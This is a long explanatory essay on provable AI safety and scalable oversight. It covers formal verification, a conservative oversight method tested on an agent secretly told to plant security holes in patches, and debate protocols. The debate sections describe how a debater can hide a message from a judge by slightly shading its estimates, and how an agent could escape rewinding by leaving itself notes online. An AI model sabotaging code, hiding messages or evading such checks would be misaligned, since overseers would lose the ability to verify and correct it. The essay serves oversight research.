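### An example: a battery on an island

Suppose an island runs its electricity at 50 Hz, and its equipment is safe as long as the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5. The frequency drops when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Once a second, a neural network reads the frequency and decides how much power a large battery should feed in or absorb. (The numbers are invented, but real grids work on the same principle.)

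The world model has two assumptions. Every 10 megawatts (MW) of surplus or shortfall moves the frequency by 0.1 Hz in a second, and changes in demand and wind never cause an imbalance of more than 20 MW. So the battery has to cope with imbalances that move the frequency by up to 0.2 Hz per second in either direction. The specification is that the frequency never leaves the safe range.

The verifier now only has to show that wherever the frequency is in the safe range, the battery's response on its own would bring it to within 0.3 Hz of 50 Hz. At 49.5 Hz, for example, the network has to feed in between 20 and 80 MW. Demand and wind can then shift the frequency by at most another 0.2 Hz, so it is still in the safe range a second later. The same argument applies to every second after that.

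There are infinitely many frequencies between 49.5 and 50.5, so nobody can try them all. But the verifier can cut the range into, say, 1,000 slices and calculate the highest and lowest output the network could give anywhere in each slice. If those limits are acceptable in all 1,000 slices, the proof is complete. If the limits for a slice aren't acceptable, the verifier can cut that slice more finely until they are, or until it finds a frequency at which the network gives a wrong output. Testing the network at 1,000 frequencies would take about as much work, but it wouldn't rule out errors at the frequencies in between.

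### The record of proof in ordinary software

The best evidence that this kind of proof works comes from conventional programs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or less than two lines per person per working day.

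The US defence research agency DARPA then tried verified software, including seL4, on real vehicles. Its HACMS programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a manned helicopter. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the programme.

CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, gives cleaner evidence because researchers tested it alongside unproved compilers. It comes with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. ARIA puts the effort at six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs and ran them through many compilers. A program should behave the same way whichever correct compiler translates it, so any difference exposes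 a bug. They reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most important open-source compilers.

They found bugs in CompCert too, but in parts that the proof did not cover. In about six years of processor time, they found no mistranslation in the proved parts. This is hard to attribute to CompCert's developers just being more careful, since they also wrote the parts with the bugs.

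Still, a software proof also relies on a world model, usually an assumption that the hardware works as its manual describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they ran on. ARIA says such proofs also don't cover badly configured systems or attackers who trick people into letting them in.

### AI systems that write verified software

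At two lines a day, people could verify little of the world's software, but AI has quickly changed this. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and a proof. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. In early 2026, Lean's developers used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

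By the autumn, companies were doing this to software in daily use. Before auditing a new virtual machine, the security firm Trail of Bits had agents build a Lean model of it, which yielded 95 machine-checked proofs (Dahlgren, *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

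Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code to prove properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent writes specifications under human guidance and a team of other agents looks for proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel accepts them. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug could not invalidate them. They show, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read that user's older messages.

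The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. That is still a lot to read, and a mistake in those lines would do the same damage as a misstated theorem in Lean.

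The proved program was also smaller than the headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, side-channel attacks and key generation among the things left out. Key generation matters a great deal because an attacker who can predict the keys does not need to break anything else.

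In all these cases AI wrote proofs about ordinary programs. None of them is a proof about an AI system.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It was meant to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system control something like a power grid only with a certificate that this was safe. If the programme succeeded, it would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. In April 2025 nine research teams were preparing applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

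Then the programme dropped large parts of the plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to expect commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme stopped this work after ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just do so. It put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

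ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as grids, saying that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In May 2026 the new programme director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

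ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android phones and software for containing AI agents. Its call for proposals set out eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to choose the next target. Paying people to attack proved software is sensible because the specification may have missed something.

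In December 2026, ARIA described the programme's toolkit as still being built and tested. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One application team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA does not yet list any certified AI controller in service.

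The change of direction is easy to defend because AI quickly learned to prove things about software. But it leaves the original idea, a gatekeeper for powerful AI in the physical world, largely untested.

### Undecidability

Some critics think the idea fails in principle. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar argument about harm.

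Suppose somebody had a perfect harm detector. For any harmless program P, they could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the detector would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

The mathematics is right, but a gatekeeper can work without a perfect detector. It can accept programs that come with a valid proof and reject the rest, including many safe ones that nobody managed to prove safe. Compilers for many programming languages have done something similar for decades, rejecting some programs that would have run correctly. Turing's problem doesn't arise for the island's controller, because it does a fixed number of multiplications each second and then stops.

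The drawback of this answer is that nobody will be able to find a safety proof for some useful systems, and a company that has just spent a billion dollars on such a system will not want to throw it away.

### Nobody can write down "harm"

Writing the specification is a more serious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

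A simpler measure used in place of harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. Suppose the island's operators let the network disconnect districts as well as run the battery. It could keep the frequency in range by cutting off the district with the hospital whenever the wind drops, and the proof would still be valid. The operators could add rules to protect the hospital and the water pumps, but those rules would not cover a woman who uses a ventilator at home.

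The paper replies that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the system should aim for, and that AI can help to draft and criticise specifications. The first point is fair but doesn't make the problem smaller. A certificate may even make it worse by giving people a reason to stop looking for what the specification left out.

A better reply is to start with safety properties that are short to specify. The paper suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. These would be worth having even if nobody ever writes a formal definition of harm. They would limit what a general-purpose AI system could do, but they would not prove that the system itself is safe.

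### A proof about the wrong world

Suppose the island also gets 40 MW through an undersea cable, and a ship's anchor cuts it. The frequency could fall to 49.3 Hz within a second. The proof contains no error, but it assumes that imbalances never exceed 20 MW.

Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that the most anyone will get for the physical world is a guarantee about a rough approximation of it, over a short time. He also doubted that AI would help much with proofs before it was too late. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for software, but 180 million lines of proof about software don't affect his main point about the physical world.

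Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The island's controller takes 31.5 million steps a year. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is about 97 percent. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is still 99.6 percent for an hour but practically zero for a year.

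So the guarantee depends on ε, whose value nobody can prove. It has to come from measurements and from engineers' judgment about things like anchors. The paper also suggests certifying a system for a limited period and then checking again, which helps only if somebody checks during that time whether the model still fits.

The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This may be true, but people may not be able to read and audit a model inside an AI system. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they would instead prove safety for a whole range of things people might do. This works well on the island, where consumers can do as they like within the 20 MW, but badly for a system that talks to people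 all day, because very little can be proved if its listeners might do anything at all.

In practice, the most useful protection is a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system is running. On the island, it would detect the missing 40 MW and hand control to a simple backup controller. The backup is necessary because just switching off the main controller would also be unsafe. However, a monitor helps only when there is enough time to react, and on the island there may be less than a second.

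### Large networks

The island's network had one input, and 1,000 slices covered its range. With two inputs, the same method needs a million boxes, and with ten it needs 10³⁰. Real verification tools are much more efficient, but in the worst case their work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its input can be many thousands of words long. As the chatbot example showed, there is also no short statement to prove about it.

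Ammann puts her hopes in neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe, and which is much easier to check than to find. The classic case is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If the controller always lowers it, the system must settle down, as a ball rolling in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Nobody could write one by hand for a complicated grid, but engineers can train a neural network to act as one, then use a small trusted checker to test whether it works. This still requires a world model, and someone has to check the certificate over the whole range of situations.

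The other option is to leave the large network unproved and check what it produces. A language model could design the island's controller and write the proof, and the operators would install only the controller. The guaranteed safe framework allows this because it doesn't restrict how the output is produced. AlphaProof Code also works this way. This approach is the most convincing version of the proposal, but it covers only work that people can turn into a checkable product. An assistant that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory acts continually, and each action would need its own certificate.

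### Guarantees about averages

Statistical guarantees are less demanding, and the simplest comes from a long record without failures. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once every million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is lower than that would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would hold only while the roads stayed much the same.

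Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on conditions staying the same. A capable agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score the actions as well, and each action gets a penalty for how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest value of

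usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets the level of caution. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the operators will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action. At some level of λ, which Overman and Bayati call λ̄, the baseline always wins, and they assume that the baseline never does harm. So λ cannot keep climbing, and in the long run harmful actions cannot exceed one in 20. Starting from λ₀, the average harm over the first T actions is at most

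α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

and the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, and nobody needs a world model.

They tested the method on 300 real programming problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security hole in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each patch and a few random files from the project.

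| Tolerated rate (α) | Patches with a planted hole accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates were close to their targets, as the theory predicts. But at the 5 percent setting, the system still accepted 15 sabotaged patches and kept only about a seventh of the unrestricted agent's advantage over the low-effort patches. The method did better on a text adventure game, where a 15 percent target cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

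This kind of guarantee would be of little use to the island, because a controller that leaves the safe range 5 percent of the time is outside it for 72 minutes a day. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, and some accidents would leave nobody alive to adjust λ.

It also relies on people finding out, reasonably soon, whether each action did harm. The experimenters knew which patches were sabotaged because they had ordered the sabotage. On a real project, a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for years. If people notice only half the harmful actions, the true rate of harmful actions can be twice the target. Where no test reveals the harm, somebody has to judge whether there was any, and they may understand the work less well than the agent that did it.

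## Debate as a protocol: what a weak judge could verify in principle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns the idea of AI systems checking each other into a zero-sum game. Two systems get the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

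"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The Alaska side points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and never gets a full comparison of the two places. A system that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

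Debate is mainly a way to train systems. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate, because a system that has learned to win should open with an answer it can defend. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can settle whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Finding one false invoice among 1,024

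Suppose a hospital has 1,024 invoices and two systems disagree about the total. The honest one puts it at £512,640 and the dishonest one at £512,940. The judge has time to look at one invoice.

The judge asks both systems for the total of invoices 1 to 512 and the total of invoices 513 to 1,024. The honest system answers £250,100 and £262,540. The dishonest system's two figures must add up to £512,940, or it loses at once, so it can't agree with the honest system on both halves. It answers £250,100 and £262,840. The judge now ignores the first half and asks for the totals of invoices 513 to 768 and 769 to 1,024.

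Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 invoices to one. The honest system lists invoice 700 at £410, the dishonest one lists it at £710, and the judge looks it up. If the dishonest system had spread the extra £300 over many invoices, the judge could have followed either half and would still have reached an invoice with a false amount. The judge has done 20 short additions and read one invoice. A million invoices would take 20 rounds.

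The judge needs to see the real invoice at the end. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin. One of the two totals also has to be right. If both systems misread invoice 12 in the same way, they never discuss it, and the judge picks a winner whose total is wrong. The easiest way to get two equally strong debaters is to use two copies of one model, which may well make the same mistakes.

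### What perfect play could achieve

Irving and colleagues use the halving trick to count prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to test one by one. But if two systems disagree about how many of them are prime, a hundred halvings narrow the disagreement to a single number, which is easy to test.

In their general result, a judge working alone can solve only problems where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can also handle the class NP, which includes factoring. With two systems, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a move for one side that works against every reply?", and each extra round adds another move and reply.

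If the number of rounds can also grow with the question at this reasonable pace, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A beginner can't tell who is winning by looking at a Go position, but can find out by counting the score after two perfect players finish the game. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

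The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and give many reasons why real debates could go worse. A judge may hold on to a false belief and reject a true premise that both debaters accept. Some arguments depend on concepts the judge doesn't know. Training could also cycle, because once both systems are honest, they may lose the ability to refute lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

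*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with perfect play, the judge also has very little to read. Suppose one debater writes out a calculation of about a billion (2³⁰) steps, each of which combines two bits into one. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong. The judge reads 30 bits to identify the step, then the step's result and its two inputs, for a total of 33 bits. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

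That result is encouraging, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. The disputed step in a real debate might be short but hard to judge, such as whether a clause would stand up in court. The theorem also relies on an all-powerful opponent to find the faulty step.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the invoice example, the honest system knows every subtotal, so it can always tell which half contains a false figure. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the "obfuscated arguments problem", which arises when the honest system can't tell. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with her example of prime numbers.

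Suppose N is a number built like RSA-896 but too long for anyone to factor. A quick test shows that N isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It argues that if N had factors, one of them would be no larger than the square root of N. It then splits the numbers up to that square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

Nine of these claims are true and one is false. The honest debater knows this, but it would have to factor N to find the false one. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten as well. After six rounds, the chance that the chosen range still contains the factor is one in a million. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reveal the flaw by accident.

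In this case the honest debater could show the judge the quick test. Most subjects have no such test. A 300-step argument that a new reactor is safe might contain one false step that neither debater can find, even if both have good evidence that the reactor is unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone planting them. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor N.

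### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already found one way around this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They call their protocol doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computing power. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater needs time of about T log T, little more than the calculation itself takes, to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power.

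The protocol requires a debater to write out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge any one of them. The opponent then points to the step it disputes. A dishonest debater can no longer just claim that a range contains no factors of N. It would have to write out every division, and there are more of them than anyone could write.

The motivating example is a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Having people read every contract in full would cost too much during training. With this protocol, a person would judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. But the debater must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. The protocol therefore doesn't work for a system that recognises a good contract as an experienced lawyer does but can't spell out every step of its reasoning.

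Human judgement also varies. Two lawyers, for example, may read the same clause differently. When a process involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome at every step and still arrive at a very improbable result, a problem the 2018 paper left open. In the doubly-efficient protocol, both debaters pick a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If either debater picks at random, the outcome is random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to prove their main theorem about variable judgement.

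The theorem limits the number of human judgements to a constant, but this constant can be enormous. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the protocol. To settle one disputed step, the judge collects 192d² log 100 separate judgements, where d is 150K and K measures how strongly the final answer depends on the probabilities at individual steps. Even if K is 1, this is at least about 20 million judgements. Nobody could run this version with human judges as it stands, though mathematicians often choose such constants for convenience, and a better proof might shrink them a lot.

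### Putting odds on each subclaim

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, again breaks arguments into parts but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly. The prover earns a reward only by predicting the direction of the estimator's error.

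In the prime example, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, because exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and it cannot tell which. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check a range immediately. The prover picks a range and claims that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten it is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better only if it could tell where the factor was.

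Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average with not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, provided that it knows the true answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

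Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 100 of the 400, or a quarter of them, to erase the majority, so the argument that the drug works has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold, as in a mathematical proof, has a ρ of 100, so a one percent doubt about each step could amount to complete doubt about the conclusion. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for less precise evidence, which seems sensible.

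The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. If N were prime, a prover that argued range by range would still lose on average and would have to find a more stable argument. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but the prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true answers.

The need for computing power and training debates also limits how complicated a debate can be. The bound on the estimator's computing power contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The reward for honesty also shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round. If ρ is 4 and a debate has ten rounds, developers would need on the order of a million debates to get much of a training signal.

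The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds the estimator step by step using the true answers, which nobody has in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models on the protocol and did not get honest play. However, results from models with about a billion parameters are weak evidence about larger ones.

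The proof also needed checking. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### True statements with a second message

All these theorems are about getting the right verdict, but a debater that argues for that verdict can still choose among many true arguments. In a debate about whether a drug is safe, it might have a dozen true points that would win and pick the three that also make a rival company look bad.

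Holland and colleagues study a precise version of this in the doubly-efficient protocol. At every step, the debater has to state a probability, which the judge accepts if it is close enough to the truth. With a K of 1, the tolerance is 1/600, so the debater can report 50.1 percent where the truth is 50. It could pass on the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question by shading all its estimates slightly upwards for "yes" and downwards for "no". The opponent would have nothing to object to, and the verdict would still be correct.

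Each estimate reveals very little, but the information adds up. If one coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time and another 49.9 percent, a single toss barely helps to tell which is which, but a million tosses are enough to tell with about 98 percent confidence. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in a debate can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the whole message has been transmitted.

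This result concerns information and leaves open whether a judge would notice the hidden message or act on it, so it doesn't prove that debaters can persuade people of anything. The message could matter more if another AI system reads the transcripts later. Holland and colleagues cite separate work on steering people by Hu and colleagues, in which language models manipulated beliefs through their use of evidence, without relying on direct falsehoods.

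One proposal is for the opponent to also look for small errors that lean in the same direction over many rounds. This would catch constant slight distortion, but it would give the judge more work. It would not stop a debater from choosing the three points about the drug that best suit its case.

### Rewinding a model that nobody trusts

Debate needs one system that argues for the truth and is as capable as its opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that people can count on having such a system. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they ask what a judge could verify with a single system that may be lying.

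A single untrusted system can prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE to a weak verifier, a result known since around 1990. But this theorem applies only if somebody can write the whole task down mathematically. It fails when the task includes a black box such as human judgement, where the verifier can ask a person a question but can't inspect the rules behind the reply.

Some tasks of this kind have no efficient check. Suppose a system claims that, out of a million essays, the number a human examiner would pass is even. Changing the examiner's opinion of one essay would make the number odd, so a verifier who skips any essay can't be sure the claim is true. Chen and colleagues credit the general proof to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

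They therefore limit themselves to robust tasks, where the result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements changes. Suppose the claim is instead that most of the essays deserve to pass, when the examiner would in fact fail 60 percent of them. To reach the wrong result, the system must misreport at least a tenth of the judgements. If the verifier checks 29 randomly chosen reports against the examiner's real opinion, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false report, whether there are a thousand essays or a billion.

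The system must not be able to fit its replies to the verifier's earlier questions, though. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prevent that. After the model works through the task, the verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each new question. The model then has no memory of the earlier questions, so its replies can't depend on them.

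For robust tasks, Guan and colleagues prove that the verifier accepts a wrong result with a probability of at most one third, however powerful the model is. Repeating the protocol ten times lowers this limit to one in 59,049. The verifier must read the task description once. After that, its work depends on the length of the input and output and on how robust the task is, and hardly at all on the size of the calculation. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI is finding results that undermine common cryptographic assumptions.

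In the paper's largest test, an image classifier stood in for the human. The task involved 67 million of the classifier's judgements, and the verifier checked about 80 of them. But the task was a simple majority vote, and the paper notes that the verifier could have estimated the result without any help from the model by sampling about as many judgements.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. This is easy to prevent for a model that only answers questions on a closed machine, but much harder for an agent with internet access, which could leave itself a message on a website.

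Rewinding would not help with the hospital's invoices either. One false invoice changes the total, and 29 random checks would miss it about 97 percent of the time. A debate leads the judge straight to it, but only if the other debater is honest.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Debate theory usually defines the correct answer as the human's opinion. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a verifier who may get a check wrong, such as a conference organizer checking a schedule one requirement at a time. They also allow for a language model that sometimes answers a fair question poorly.

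The bound on accepting false claims holds whatever the model says, but each application must supply a limit on how often the person checks wrongly. If there are enough rounds to reach the acceptance threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

A protocol sometimes can't meet its targets for both kinds of error. Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time, the person makes a mistake in 5 percent of checks, and the model always answers well. Each check then has at most a 55 percent chance of passing a false claim.

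| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

A hospital that wanted to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones could not do both, however many checks it required. It would need better checks or a more careful person. More checks may even make the person less careful, because they would have to spread the same effort over more of them.

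Breaking the work up can still help if the smaller checks are much easier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers). Five small random checks meet both targets, while doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort does not. However, they assumed rather than measured how demanding each task would be, and their simulations used a second language model in place of the person.

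The limit on human error is the hardest part to establish, because it has to hold after anything the model might have said earlier in the conversation. A hospital could measure how often its staff misread an invoice on an ordinary day, but they may do so far more often after an hour of talking to a system that is trying to confuse them.

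## Debate in experiments: what weak judges have verified so far

Experimenters can measure how often a judge goes wrong after listening to AI systems, because the questions come from benchmarks with answer keys that the judge never sees. Usually, a strong model plays both debaters and a weaker model plays the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive.

Experimenters also need a baseline to compare debate with. They can let the judge answer alone, or they can use consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge without an opponent. In the older form of consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues note that both human and AI judges have done better with debate than with this form of consultancy. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whatever answer it came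 up with. If it is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it also scores 75 percent, and debate has to beat that score to be useful.

### Judges who cannot see the text

The first encouraging results came from reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters, and judges were even more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate in this setting in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

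When the judge can't see the story, the honest debater can win by quoting the sentence that settles the question. This advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. These tasks are closer to the problem people will have with very capable systems, because people will usually be able to look at the program or plan but will have difficulty understanding it.

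### One critique from a stronger model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and agrees or disagrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, where the judge hears only the proposer defending its own work.

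The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind some example grids and applies it to a new one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post the same researchers rewrote in June, added over 700 hard maths problems.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for approving correct solutions and another for rejecting wrong ones. The score for approvals is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's approvals that are right and R is the share of correct solutions that it approves. The score for rejections is calculated the same way. If 60.8 percent of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60.8 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it never rejects a wrong one.

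The table gives the macro-F1 for each pair of models. (The numbers with a B are model sizes, in billions of parameters.)

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge sees solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
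| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
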